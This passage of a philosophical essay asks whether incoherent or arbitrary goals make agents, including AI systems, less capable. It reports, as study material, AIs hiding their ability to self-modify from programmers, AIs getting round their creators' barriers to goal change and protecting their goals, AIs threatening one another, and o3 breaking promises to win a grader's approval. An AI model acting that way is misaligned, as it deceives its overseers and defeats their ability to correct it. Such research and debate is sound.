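Hedden calls this pattern "Diachronic Tragedy". It occurs when someone performs a series of actions even though, at every point, they would have preferred another series that was in some sense available. Many philosophers infer that preferences which lead to such tragedies must be irrational, but Hedden thinks rationality applies only to decisions a person can make at a particular moment. The nobleman may be unable at twenty to decide what he will do at sixty, and at sixty he can't change what he did at twenty. Each of his decisions may be the best one available at the time, just as two prisoners who betray each other may both reason correctly and still end up worse off than if neither had.

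Hedden compares the pattern to a symptom that can come from several diseases or from none. He thinks circular preferences are probably irrational because there cannot be more reason to want apple pie than blueberry, more reason to want blueberry than cherry, and more reason to want cherry than apple. This reason has nothing to do with losing money.

If Hedden is right, the wavering man's extra five minutes of pain do not prove that his preferences are irrational. But he still suffers the extra pain, and the nobleman has still wasted $100,000. A political rival estimating the nobleman's future influence could ignore the philosophical dispute and add up the donations.

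The feeling that somebody has behaved foolishly is also not a reliable guide to how much they have lost. Doody (2019), in *If There Are No Diachronic Norms of Rationality*, compares contestants on two imaginary game shows. Each contestant puts a $50 voucher into one of two boxes and then chooses a box to keep. The fickle contestant puts the voucher in the box with a beach holiday, suddenly decides that she would rather ski, and takes the other box. The unlucky contestant doesn't know which holiday is in which box. She puts the voucher in the box that she sensibly guesses holds her favourite, finds out that she guessed wrong, and also takes the box without the voucher.

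Both contestants go home without the $50, but only the fickle one seems irrational. Doody's explanation is that people want to be able to tell a flattering story about themselves, partly because others don't want unpredictable teammates. The fickle contestant could have hidden her change of mind by taking the beach holiday, but no choice of box would have hidden the other contestant's bad luck. If Doody is right, people may call a sequence of choices irrational because it is embarrassing, even when it costs no more than an ordinary losing bet.

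### Incoherence that nobody can exploit

The wavering man loses five minutes because his conflict affects what he chooses. Hedden also describes a kind of incoherence that no trader could exploit. His example concerns beliefs instead of goals and uses three possible worlds. We can picture them as the possible outcomes of a horse race that exactly one of Ash, Birch and Cedar must win.

A bettor has 0.7 confidence that Ash will win and 0 confidence that Ash will lose. She has 0 confidence that Birch will win and 0.8 that Birch will lose, and the same for Cedar. She has only 0.9 confidence that one of the horses will win, although one must. These numbers break the laws of probability, which require her confidence in Ash winning and her confidence in Ash losing to add up to 1.

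Hedden shows that someone like this isn't open to a "Dutch book", a set of bets that together guarantee a loss, although philosophers often argue that she must be. Suppose she multiplies each possible gain or loss by her confidence that it will happen, and rejects any bet with a negative total. She has no confidence in anything that would be false if Ash won, so she gives no weight to what she might gain if Ash didn't win. She will therefore reject any bet that would lose her money if Ash won, and no bookmaker can guarantee that she will lose.

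The same is presumably true of goals. A patient who hopes that her operation is already over loses nothing by hoping so if nobody offers her pills. A conflict among an agent's preferences makes it a worse planner only if the conflict affects its choices, and some conflicts may never do so.

An agent can avoid a guaranteed loss and still plan badly. Hedden's bettor has 0.7 confidence that Ash will win a horse race but treats the win as certain. She would therefore bet her house on Ash to win a dollar, and she would lose the house if Birch won.

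An agent can also be exploitable and do well. Podgorski reports Richard Pettigrew's argument about people whose impatience makes them exploitable. One such person, whom Podgorski calls Subira, might prefer five units of pleasure now to ten in a month. If she became perfectly patient, nobody could exploit her in this way. But she would then wait for the ten units even when she had only one offer and no risk of exploitation, which would be a mistake by her present standard. How much harm exploitable preferences do depends on how often the agent meets offers that bring out the conflict between them. Even an ordinary hospital that charges for cancelled operations could cost the wavering man money every week, so the offers don't have to come from a cunning trader.

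### Whether irrational agents are less successful

Greene makes the most ambitious attempt to connect irrationality with failure. He argues that bias towards the present makes agents less successful. His evidence includes everyday examples, such as people who save too little for retirement, keep smoking, or neglect small dental problems until they need root canals. He also cites children who can't resist eating one marshmallow and so miss the chance to have two.

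These people may well lead worse lives. But whether they planned badly by their own standards depends on what they wanted. If a smoker consistently cares very little about her health at seventy, she may be getting what she wants. Podgorski also points out that any bias towards the near future, consistent or not, can reduce a person's overall welfare. Exploitation is a more specific problem because it leaves people worse off from each of their own biased points of view.

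Greene also argues that preferring future pleasures to past ones can make an agent less successful if the agent wants to avoid regret. Suppose Billy gives no weight to past pleasures and never chooses an option he knows he will regret when he has one he knows he will never regret. He can have ten cookies now or a morsel of cookie later. If he eats the ten cookies, they will then mean nothing to him, and he will wish he still had the morsel to look forward to. According to Greene, Billy will never regret choosing the morsel, so he must choose it. A diner with similar preferences who was offered a free meal would put it off until the last possible night, and might never eat it if the offer never expired.

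Podgorski thinks that the argument, in the version Greene wrote with Sullivan, overlooks a regret. If Billy chooses the morsel, he will regret it at once, because both treats are still in the future and he has picked the smaller one. This objection seems right, and even if Greene could answer it, Billy's choice would be at least partly due to his rule about regret, since a boy with the same bias and no such rule would eat the ten cookies.

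Greene's broader theory ties rationality to success much more directly. He thinks that rational ways of deciding are those that reliably produce what is valuable, given what the agent believes. This would help explain why irrational agents tend to do worse. But Greene intends his theory to apply once an agent's goals are fixed, and he compares his work to self-help books that promise to help readers achieve whatever goals they have. By that standard, a machine that counted sand as efficiently as possible would have little to improve. Greene's account gives a good reason to expect irrational agents to fail, but that reason doesn't apply to this machine, because the account does not treat counting sand as irrational. Counting sand might well be irrational on Parfit's account, but that account gives no similar reason to expect the machine to fail.

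## Whether a capable agent would repair, avoid or exploit such a weakness

Almost everyone could agree that the wavering man plans his week badly, but they disagree about what a more capable version of him would do. Bostrom's defenders expect him to work around the conflict and keep his odd indifference. Critics like Müller and Cannon expect him to notice that the indifference makes no sense and give it up. He might also do neither, because the conflict does him too little harm to matter or is too hard to remove.

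### Three ways to choose over time

Philosophers distinguish naive, sophisticated and resolute ways for an agent to handle a choice it expects to see differently later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* introduces them with the example of Ulysses, who has to sail past an island where the sirens' song makes sailors want to stay forever. He would most like to hear the song unrestrained and then sail home.

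A naive chooser assumes that he will stick to whichever plan looks best now, so a naive Ulysses sails past the Sirens unrestrained and never gets home. A sophisticated chooser predicts what he will want at each later stage and picks the best of the plans he would actually carry out. A sophisticated Ulysses has his crew tie him to the mast, because he would rather get home with some humiliation than not at all. A resolute chooser adopts the plan that looks best at the start and sticks to it even if he later wants something else.

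The wavering man in the clinic example was naive. On Monday he swapped 60 minutes of pain on Wednesday for 600 on Tuesday, expecting to go through with it, and on Tuesday he swapped the 600 for 65 on Wednesday. With foresight, he would realize on Monday that accepting the first offer leads to the 65 minutes. His real choice is then between 60 minutes and 65, so he declines. His week depends on how he chooses:

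| How he chooses | First offer | Second offer | Pain he ends up with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naively | Accepts | Accepts | 65 minutes on Wednesday |
| With foresight, but unable to bind himself | Declines | Never receives it | 60 minutes on Wednesday |
| With foresight, and able to bind himself | Accepts | Cannot accept | 600 minutes on Tuesday |
| Resolutely | Accepts | Refuses | 600 minutes on Tuesday |

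It is unclear whether he could be resolute. By Tuesday morning he badly wants to avoid the pain, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy asks what it would mean for an agent to choose against its own preferences. If he goes through with the pain because he values keeping to his plans, that value is one of his preferences, so he is doing what he most wants. If he doesn't value it, nothing seems to hold him to the plan.

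Some philosophers think that rational people sometimes stick to plans against their current preferences. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* (2007), Michael Bratman holds that people should generally avoid changing a plan in ways they will later regret. This is sensible advice for someone who keeps putting off saving for retirement until next month. Whether it gives the wavering man a reason to stick to his plan depends on how he feels on Wednesday about Tuesday's pain. If he looks back on the ten hours of agony with horror, he won't be glad he stuck to the plan.

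An agent doesn't always need foresight to avoid being exploited. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, describe consumers whose tastes change but who spend exactly as someone with fixed tastes would. Suppose a woman has $90 to spend over three days and values each doubling of a day's spending equally. On the first day she cares about all three days equally, so she spends $30 and plans to spend the same on each of the others. On the second day she cares twice as much about that day as about the third, so she spends $40 and leaves $20. If she had foreseen this, she would still have spent $30 on the first day, because that is the best amount however she later divides the rest. Someone who had always cared about the three days in the ratio 3:4:2 would have spent the same amounts. Selden and Wei show that nobody trading with such a consumer in a market could manipulate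 her into impoverishing herself.

Foresight doesn't always protect an agent from such a weakness. Dougherty's patient can predict that she will take both pills and still take them, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that some money pumps work even on people who foresee every trade.

### Binding oneself in advance

Foresight saves the wavering man five minutes, but it stops him from getting what he most wants on Monday, which is to move all his pain to Tuesday. To get that, he has to stop himself from backing out. He could ask the clinic to make the booking irrevocable, as Ulysses orders his crew to ignore his pleas.

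He could also arrange a penalty for cancelling. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a retirement scheme that charges its members for taking money out early. On Tuesday, cancelling spares the wavering man 600 minutes of pain and adds 65, so he would cancel unless the penalty was worse than another 535 minutes of pain. On Monday, he would willingly give something up for a device that worked. If being bound caused him ten minutes of pain on Wednesday, he would count that as ten minutes instead of sixty.

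The ability to bind himself therefore helps the man carry out a plan that most people would call crazy. He suffers for ten hours on Tuesday, as he preferred on Monday, instead of ending up with the 60 minutes on Wednesday that a sensible person would have chosen. Similarly, a machine that ignored future Tuesdays could rent out its factory for Tuesday under a contract that did not let it buy the day back. It would lose a day's production that it had not cared about when it signed, but it would no longer pay to undo its own decision.

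Some ways for an agent to bind its future choices work better than others. *Planning Problems for Sophisticated Agents with Present Bias* (2016) models a project as a network of steps and considers an agent that can pay at the outset to place rewards for itself along the route. This sometimes helps, but in other cases the agent's reward still falls exponentially short of the best possible one. Deleting options, as a deadline does, is a powerful remedy. A program that can edit its own code or hand control to another program might be able to delete options much more reliably than a person can.

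### Repairing conflicts and keeping goals

An agent that could rewrite itself might remove the conflict altogether. Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, argues that self-improving systems would try to make their behaviour approximate that of a rational economic agent. He gives the reasoning briefly in a talk about the paper, *AGI-08 Talk* (2009):

1. A system that improves its own software benefits for the rest of its existence, so a capable system has a strong reason to look for improvements.
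2. Unless an agent behaves as if it were maximizing expected utility, it is open to losing resources for nothing, by its own standards. If its preferences among three cities were circular, for example, it could keep driving between them until it had used up its time and energy.
3. Competition in markets and in nature removes only the weaknesses that rivals are currently exploiting. A system that can examine its own design can look for every possible weakness.
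4. It therefore has an incentive to remove all its irrationalities, "if it is not too expensive in terms of resources".

Omohundro also expects such a system to protect its utility function, which is the goal preservation that Häggström appeals to. Together with the argument for self-repair, this implies that an agent has reason to remove conflicts that leave it worse off by its own standards, but not to remove a goal merely because people find it arbitrary.

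The wavering man could end the conflict either by starting to care about future Tuesdays or by ceasing to mind pain on Tuesdays when they arrive. If he starts caring, he will decline the clinic's first offer and have 60 minutes of pain on Wednesday. If he stops minding, he will accept the first offer, refuse the second, and have no pain that he cares about. On Monday he would therefore choose to stop minding.

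He would make the same choice on a Tuesday, provided the change took effect the next day. He cares about today's pain, but he is still indifferent to pain next Tuesday, and he doesn't want his future self to give up a pleasant Wednesday to avoid it. So he has no reason on any day of the week to prefer the repair that Parfit would recommend. If he could repair himself as he liked, he would become the steady man, who is just as open to Parfit's criticism but much harder to exploit.

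The asymmetry has exceptions. A man who would otherwise keep losing five minutes might accept caring about future Tuesdays if no other repair were available. The wide search for coherence that Petersen describes could also lead an agent to drop an arbitrary exception that caused it no losses, but Omohundro's argument gives no reason to expect this. *Reflection and Self-Modification Make It All Harder*, from the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Soares's book, predicts that an AI that keeps modifying itself will probably reach a point where its core preferences hardly change, and that it could be content with "weird" goals.

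### A bias that outlasts its repair

Impatience is another case where a repair can remove a conflict and keep what people criticize. Miller and Yampolskiy (2019), in *An AGI with Time-Inconsistent Preferences*, imagine an agent that discounts hyperbolically, dividing any payment by 1 + *t*, where *t* is the number of days until it arrives. On Tuesday the agent will have to choose between 16 units of money that day and 30 on Wednesday. On Monday the 16 counts for 8 and the 30 for 10, so the agent wants to wait for the 30. On Tuesday the 16 counts in full and the 30 counts for 15, so it takes the 16.

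Miller and Yampolskiy suggest that the agent could rewrite itself on Monday to divide by 1 + *t* + *m* instead, where *m* is the number of days since the rewrite. On Tuesday *m* is 1, so the 16 counts for 16/2, or 8, and the 30 counts for 30/3, or 10. The agent therefore waits, as it wanted to on Monday. After the rewrite, it will always weigh any two days against each other as it did on Monday.

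The agent no longer reverses its decisions, so nobody can charge it for changing its mind, but it is still not impartial about time. It will always count the day of the rewrite twice as heavily as the day after, and ten times as heavily as a day nine days later. If it had rewritten itself on Tuesday, it would have taken the 16 and permanently favoured Tuesday. What it cares about therefore depends on when it happened to make the repair, which seems at least as arbitrary as ordinary impatience.

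The agent would not make itself perfectly patient, because by its standard on Monday, a perfectly patient successor would give up too much that day for the sake of later days. It wants its future selves to share its bias toward Monday, and the rewrite achieves this.

### Reasons to leave a weakness alone

Such a repair may not be possible. Miller and Yampolskiy note that an AI's creators might prevent it from changing its goals, perhaps because they believed the goals were already good. Omohundro doubts that such barriers would hold, because a capable system would treat them as problems to solve. Even if its designers gave it a revulsion to editing its own code, it might build another agent to do the work.

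Repairs can also be dangerous for the agent that makes them. Omohundro observes that a small mistake that altered a system's goals could make it behave badly, by its present standards, for the rest of its existence. He therefore expects such systems to study themselves carefully before changing anything. *Let's talk about "Convergent Rationality"* objects that his argument assumes the AI is already fairly rational. A system that doesn't consider the future effects of its choices may never notice that it needs repair.

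Miller and Yampolskiy give further reasons for delay. An AI might leave its inconsistent preferences in place to hide from its programmers that it could change itself, in which case its apparent incoherence would be poor evidence that it was weak. An AI might also control its future self by making that self less intelligent or less informed, so that it would have to trust the earlier plan. This would handicap the AI and could be disastrous if the future self met a situation that the plan had not covered.

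Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, challenges the broader idea that capable AI would become an expected-utility maximizer to avoid exploitation. An expected-utility maximizer's preferences have to satisfy four conditions, and he knows of no money pump against agents that violate the one called continuity. Suppose an agent would pay a penny to avoid a one in ten chance of some disaster, and would still pay a penny if the chance were one in a trillion. This violates continuity, but the agent is not certain to lose anything, since its penny buys a slightly smaller risk. An agent could therefore be safe from money pumps without maximizing expected utility.

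Bales also doubts that capable agents would make themselves completely immune to exploitation. Companies face fierce competition, yet many of their boards decide by majority vote, which can produce circular preferences. Suppose that on a three-person board, Alice and Bob prefer X to Y, Bob and Carol prefer Y to Z, and Carol and Alice prefer Z to X. The board then prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X. Companies presumably keep voting this way because the weakness rarely does them much harm. To exploit it, someone would have to know about it and be in a position to offer the right trades. A rival who could do that could often use fraud or threats instead, which also work on people with consistent preferences.

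Making an agent immune to exploitation also has drawbacks. Effort spent on making an AI's preferences consistent could have gone into teaching it about the stock market, and maximizing expected utility exactly may require more computation than any real system could manage. The agent may also see the repair itself as a loss. Jones, the ice-cream lover with circular preferences, could escape the money pump by coming to prefer chocolate to vanilla. She would then sometimes pay to swap vanilla for chocolate. Because she currently prefers vanilla, she would see this as paying for something worse.

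Bales concludes that the threat of exploitation might still push AI towards behaving like an expected-utility maximizer, especially in situations it often meets or where others are likely to take advantage of it. This is a weaker claim than Omohundro's, but it still gives little reason to hope that strange goals will keep machines weak. The weaknesses most likely to survive are those that harm the machine least, so a machine could keep them and still be very capable, just as a company can be very profitable even if its board has circular preferences.

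### When irrationality pays

An agent may even do better by becoming less rational. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that being "inalienably and manifestly rational" is not always an advantage in a conflict. Parfit illustrated this with a case he called "Schelling's Answer to Armed Robbery", which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells.

A robber breaks into a man's house and threatens to shoot his children unless he opens the safe where he keeps his gold. The man has called the police, but they will take about fifteen minutes to arrive. He realizes that giving up the gold probably won't save anyone, because the robber won't want to leave witnesses who could describe his car. But the man has a drug that makes people irrational for a short time. He takes it and reels about the room, saying, "Go ahead. I love my children. So please kill them." Nothing the robber does can now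 make the man open the safe, so the robber's only sensible course is to leave before the police arrive.

Taking the drug was rational. It worked because the robber could see its effects and his plan depended on the man responding sensibly to threats. But it also left the man unable to plan, so he might have burned to death if the house had caught fire.

A strange goal could give an agent the same protection without damaging its reasoning. Parfit's man ignores threats about next Tuesday but plans competently for Wednesday. In his talk, Omohundro argues that systems protect their utility functions, but one of his exceptions is an agent that gives itself a desire for revenge. Revenge often does the avenger more harm than good, so enemies may not believe a purely practical agent's threats to retaliate. They would believe an agent that visibly wanted revenge for its own sake, and might leave it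 alone.

Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle is a less violent example. A billionaire will pay someone a million dollars if, at midnight, she intends to drink a toxin the following afternoon that will make her painfully ill for a day. She will get the money before the time comes to drink, and she can keep it without drinking. But she knows she will have no reason to drink once she has the money, so she can hardly intend to. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a superstitious fear of being jinxed for backing out might help her form the intention. A desire to carry out every plan for its own sake, even after it had become pointless, would presumably help too.

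### Goals that change under pressure

In *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström argue that an AI might often change its goals because of how others would treat it. They think this would usually happen only if the AI expects the change to serve its old goals better, cares how others will act towards it, and has goals that others can at least partly see.

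Suppose an AI promises to reward Alice if she cooperates. Once she has cooperated, the AI would gain nothing by rewarding her, so she doesn't believe the promise or cooperate. If the AI visibly gave itself a strong dislike of breaking its word, she would have a reason to trust it. It could likewise protect itself from blackmail by acquiring a strong dislike of giving in.

Some of the new goals an agent might give itself would be bizarre. If two agents had to agree on how to split $100 or get nothing, one that could not bear to receive less than $80 would probably get that much from an ordinary opponent, but if both had changed themselves in this way, neither would get anything. A paperclip maximizer that expected to meet enemies might make itself hate green paperclips, so that its enemies would produce them to hurt it and thereby serve its original goal. Hating green paperclips is at least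 as senseless as loving paperclips of every colour, but a good planner would have chosen to hate them because doing so led to more paperclips.

Pressure can also make an agent's goal more sensible. In Häggström's example, a stronger AI that wants to preserve ecosystems gives a paperclip maximizer an ultimatum. It can read the maximizer's source code. If the maximizer adopts the same goal, the stronger AI will maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips, as big as Mount Kebnekaise in Sweden, and the two of them will preserve ecosystems everywhere else. A maximizer normally keeps its goal because it expects this to produce more paperclips, but here it can expect more paperclips if it gives the goal up.

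Häggström notes that the maximizer would agree under either of the two classical theories of rational choice, but apparently not under functional decision theory. Roughly, that theory tells an agent to choose as if its choice also determined any accurate prediction of its behaviour. An AI that could read the maximizer's code and see that it would never give in might not bother to threaten it. The maximizer would then have some of the protection that Parfit's man got from his drug, without having to become irrational.

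A powerful paperclip maximizer could make the same kind of offer to a conservationist AI by threatening to burn every forest and promising to spare one continent. The conservationist would have the same reason to accept, because the ultimatum does not depend on ecosystems being more worthwhile than paperclips. Such threats spread the stronger agent's goals, whether or not those goals make sense.

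In a harsh enough environment, agents might give up nearly everything they originally wanted. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström imagine many AIs with the same technology competing for barely enough resources to survive. If an AI could gain even a slight advantage by adopting goals that made it a better ally or a more frightening enemy, AIs that kept too much of their original goals would die out. But an AI that quickly became the most powerful agent would have little reason to change its goals, since it would not need to worry about how others treated it.

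## What trained AI systems show about strange goals and competence

The clinics, pie traders and ultimatums in these arguments are invented, but engineers have trained many real systems on odd objectives. If senseless goals generally made agents less competent, we should see some sign of it in how those systems perform.

### Training a system on almost any reward

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. Engineers write the rule that assigns rewards, called the reward function, and the learning procedure works the same way whatever the rule. Dung argues that an analogue of the orthogonality thesis holds for these systems, because engineers can train one to excel at maximizing more or less any reward function. Even a large model capable of very sophisticated processing can learn to pursue something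 as simple as a video game score.

Some of his evidence comes from reward functions that engineers got wrong. Game-playing systems frequently become very good at scoring points through useless behavior that their designers did not intend, such as moving in circles indefinitely.

Dung allows for a few exceptions. If rewards come too rarely, a system that starts out acting more or less at random may never earn one to learn from. How rarely rewards come seems to have little to do with how sensible the goal is. Rewards for curing a disease and for stacking exactly a million paperclips might both come too rarely.

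He also leaves open whether a wide variety of reward functions could produce the ability to solve a wide range of complex real-world problems. A system that earns points by circling only has to be good at circling. A system trained only on paperclip counts might never become good at science or persuasion, and Railton's hypothesis that ethical and other learning have a common basis would be one reason to expect such gaps. If broad ability does require particular rewards, that requirement indirectly limits which goals a very capable system could have.

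Language models may offer a way around this problem. They acquire much of their knowledge by learning to predict text before any reinforcement learning, so engineers could start with a broadly capable model and introduce an odd reward only at the end. But Dung notes that a system's final goal is harder to identify if its training did not consist of reinforcement learning. Some philosophers think that systems trained purely on examples cannot have goals.

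Even in reinforcement learning, the reward function may not determine what goal the system ends up pursuing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, describe an agent that was rewarded for collecting a coin but learned to run to the right instead. Researchers still cannot reliably predict such results. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, tested agents from more than 100 different training sequences in more than 250 unfamiliar environments to learn more about which goals they would pursue. Dung's argument therefore shows that engineers can train a system to be very good at earning an odd reward, but it leaves open whether that system has an odd final goal. To find out, one would have to watch what the system does when the reward and its apparent goal favor different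 actions.

### Orderly preferences with strange contents

Nobody writes a list of final goals for a language model, but researchers can ask it to choose between outcomes and check whether its choices are consistent. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested 23 models this way, using 500 short descriptions of possible outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They showed each model two outcomes at a time, asked which it preferred, and repeated the question with the order swapped.

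They then looked for circular preferences like those of Jones, the ice-cream lover. These became rarer as models became more capable, and the largest models had circular preferences in fewer than 1% of randomly chosen trios of outcomes. The more capable models also came closer to valuing a gamble at the average value of its possible results, as an expected-utility maximizer would.

These orderly preferences were sometimes bizarre. Mazeika and colleagues calculated from the answers of OpenAI's GPT-4o that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life. It also valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To compare different numbers of lives, they fitted a curve of the form U(N) = *a* ln N + *b*, where U(N) is the value placed on N lives, and *a* and *b* depend on the country. The curve often fitted very well, which is strange because it implies that going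 from one life to two adds the same value, *a* ln 2, as going from one million lives to two million.

Parfit would presumably criticize a concern for strangers that varied tenfold with their nationality, much as he criticizes the Within-a-Mile-Altruist. In this study, more capable models had more coherent preferences, and a capable model still had some very questionable ones. This counts against the idea that arbitrary preferences make a system generally incompetent. Such preferences might still make a system somewhat less competent, because nobody compared GPT-4o with an otherwise identical model that valued all lives equally.

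*AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova et al., 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose, because people often say they want one thing and choose another. In one experiment, models chose between doing a set number of items and doing twice as many. Some tasks were tedious, such as converting temperatures or alphabetizing words, and others were creative, such as inventing metaphors. The models generally chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, even after accounting for how much text each version required. In other experiments, they preferred scientific and technical work to real estate, and avoided questions where an honest answer would be unwelcome.

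More capable models again had fewer circular preferences. They were also more averse to tedium, although training often rewards models for doing tedious work. Wang and colleagues could find no obvious source in training for the dislike of real estate either. An aversion to tedium makes sense in people, who have limited time and get bored, but its purpose is less clear in a program that will process whatever task comes next. If such a model had a tedious task, such as counting sand, it might try to reduce the amount of work.

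Wang and colleagues measured which tasks the models picked, so their results don't show whether the models did the disliked tasks badly. Several models also strongly favoured an option because of its position on the page. The researchers treated this as noise and corrected for it before ranking the tasks, just as Mazeika and colleagues averaged over both orders. But this preference is about as arbitrary as indifference to Tuesdays. The models are therefore somewhat less orderly than their fitted rankings suggest, and anyone who controls how options appear could exploit this.

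Consistent choices may not amount to goals. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted rankings to seven models' choices about religions, animals, countries and policies. On average, the rankings predicted about 94% of the choices not used to fit them. But the paper reports that the outcomes the models preferred failed to act as incentives for their behaviour. Wang and colleagues mention another attempt to use models' preferences to improve their performance, which also had no reliable effect.

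A paperclip maximizer would work harder for more paperclips. If a model consistently ranks one outcome above another but makes no extra effort to bring it about, its ranking seems more like an opinion than a final goal. Mazeika and colleagues found some evidence that models' rankings are related to their choices. When asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a museum fire, the largest models named the option they ranked highest more than 60% of the time. But naming a painting takes no effort, so this doesn't show that the models would do much to save it.

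### Errors that serve no goal

Another way to look for strange goals is to study how models fail. A system that pursued the wrong goal competently would keep making the same kind of mistake, whereas a muddled system would make different mistakes each time. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tried to measure the balance between the two. They gave models the same question or task at least 30 times and split the total error into two parts:

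Error = Bias² + Variance

A model's error consists of bias, which stays the same across attempts, as when a clock always runs ten minutes fast, and variance, which changes between attempts, as when a clock is sometimes fast and sometimes slow. Hägele and colleagues call variance's share of the total error "error-incoherence". They measured it in several models from 2025, using science and general-knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI safety.

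The longer a model reasoned, or the more actions it took, the greater the share of its error that came from variance. This pattern arose partly because hard questions take longer, but it also held when the researchers compared longer and shorter attempts at the same question. In one family of models, larger models were more coherent on easy questions but tended to be less coherent on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

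Hägele and colleagues also trained models to imitate a simple optimizer, a procedure that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function. As the models grew, bias fell faster than variance, meaning that they learned the correct goal sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently. The paper concludes that future AI systems are more likely to cause something like industrial accidents than to pursue a wrong goal consistently.

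A high share of variance does not mean that a model is less competent, however. Suppose an older model has a total error of 40, with 20 from bias and 20 from variance, and a newer one has a total of 10, with 2 from bias and 8 from variance. Error-incoherence has risen from 50% to 80%, but the newer model makes less of both kinds of error. Some of the remaining variance may also be easy to remove. When the researchers averaged several attempts at a question, variance fell in proportion to the number of attempts, so ten attempts left about a tenth of it. (This is harder for a system acting in the world, which usually cannot take its first nine attempts back.)

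We can learn little about senseless goals from these results, because the targets in the experiments were sensible, like answering correctly or passing a program's tests. Random mistakes would hamper a system trying to cure malaria just as much as one trying to make paperclips. Hägele and colleagues also warn that their conclusion might not hold if the training objective were itself wrong. As models improved, their variance and their departures from the objective would both shrink, so the remaining error would come mainly from the objective. A capable model trained on a bad objective would then pursue it consistently.

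Error-incoherence would also fail to detect the wavering man's weakness. A machine that rented out its factory every Monday and paid to get it back every Tuesday would show no variance, even though it kept undoing its own decisions.

Research on emergent misalignment comes closer to comparing a system before and after it acquires objectionable tendencies. Emergent misalignment occurs when further training on a narrow task makes a model misbehave in unrelated situations. For example, a model trained to write insecure code might start giving malicious advice about marriage. Researchers could test such a model's general abilities before and after the training to see whether they fell.

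Even a clear fall in capability would be hard to interpret. Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, point out that tests can confuse misalignment with a loss of capability. A model that has become worse at understanding questions will give some alarming answers by accident. The training that produces an objectionable tendency might also damage the model's abilities directly, in which case the tendency would not have caused the decline.

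Domingues and colleagues designed a benchmark to separate these possibilities. It tracks eight kinds of misaligned behaviour alongside capability, coherence and refusals to answer, and compares results with those on matched harmless prompts. They applied it to eight models and 13 sets of training data, and found that models with similar overall rates of misalignment could misbehave in very different ways. Generalizing about what "misaligned" models can do is therefore risky. A more useful question is whether models with one particular objectionable tendency lose more ability than models given the same amount of harmless training.

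### Traits that spread along with skill

Højmark and colleagues provide some evidence against the view that training a system to be more capable also makes its aims more sensible, as we would expect if abilities and sensible values tended to develop together. They studied models that seek reward, meaning the models act on their beliefs about what the grader (the process that scores their work) will approve of. This can be hard to detect because, whenever the grader rewards the right thing, a model that aims for the grader's approval behaves identically to one that aims for what its developers want.

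To tell them apart, the researchers made two copies of a model and trained them on invented documents. In one experiment, one copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. Both then faced a task that they could complete only by breaking an explicit promise. Højmark and colleagues ran this test on an early and a late version of OpenAI's o3, both from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. The results were as follows:

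| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader supposedly rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. The late version was already breaking promises at close to the 87% rate before it had learned anything from the documents. Across 14 programming tests, models also increasingly followed the grader's supposed preferences over those of users or developers as training went on, even on matters as trivial as which quotation marks to use.

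If a model wants a grader's approval for its own sake, that goal seems open to criticism. A student who wanted high marks without caring what they were for would be missing the point of education, even if the marks were good. Yet this tendency grew during training meant to make the model more capable. Højmark and colleagues note that training may be unable to remove it, because a model that correctly guesses what the grader will reward will score as well as one with better aims.

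But the experiment cannot show that approval was the model's *final* goal. A model that sought approval only as a means to something else, such as avoiding changes to its goals, would produce the same result. The effect may also not occur in all models. vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried and failed to replicate it on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. Differences in the amount or variety of training might explain this, but one failed replication on a different model leaves many other explanations open.

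A trait can also spread through training without earning any reward itself. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation, which biologists use to describe natural selection, to reinforcement learning. In its simplest form, the equation is

Δz = Cov(w, z) / w̄

where Δz is the change in how common a trait is, w is how strongly training favours each attempt, and w̄ is the average of w. The covariance, Cov(w, z), is positive if attempts that display the trait tend to do better than others.

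Suppose that a model mentions paperclips in 20% of its attempts at some task. Those attempts earn an average reward of 0.7, perhaps because the model picked up the habit from good engineering manuals, and the rest earn 0.5. The average reward is then 0.54, and the covariance between mentioning paperclips and reward is 0.032. If training makes each attempt more or less common in proportion to its reward, the share that mention paperclips will rise by 0.032/0.54, or about six percentage points, even though nobody rewarded the model for mentioning them.

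The paper tests the idea on a small artificial learner whose reward depends only on the quality of an action. Under the same reward function, a trait's frequency changes differently over training depending on how closely the trait correlates with quality and how common it is at first. The Price equation tracks these changes very well. A trait that is absent at the start cannot spread, however helpful it might have been.

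Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces a related framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. One such pressure may favour reward-seeking. Højmark and colleagues expect further reinforcement learning to make models rely on it more, because following the grader's preferences scores well in many environments. A habit of working out those preferences could help in all of them, unlike a trick that only wins one game.

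Training can spread traits that are not sensible. It tends to remove habits that reduce reward, preserve or spread those that accompany reward, and put no direct pressure on those that make no difference to it. If a machine's indifference to future Tuesdays led it to keep undoing its own work, and this lowered its score, training would probably weaken the indifference. A pointless final goal that never lowered the score would not face this pressure.

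### Agents that keep putting things off

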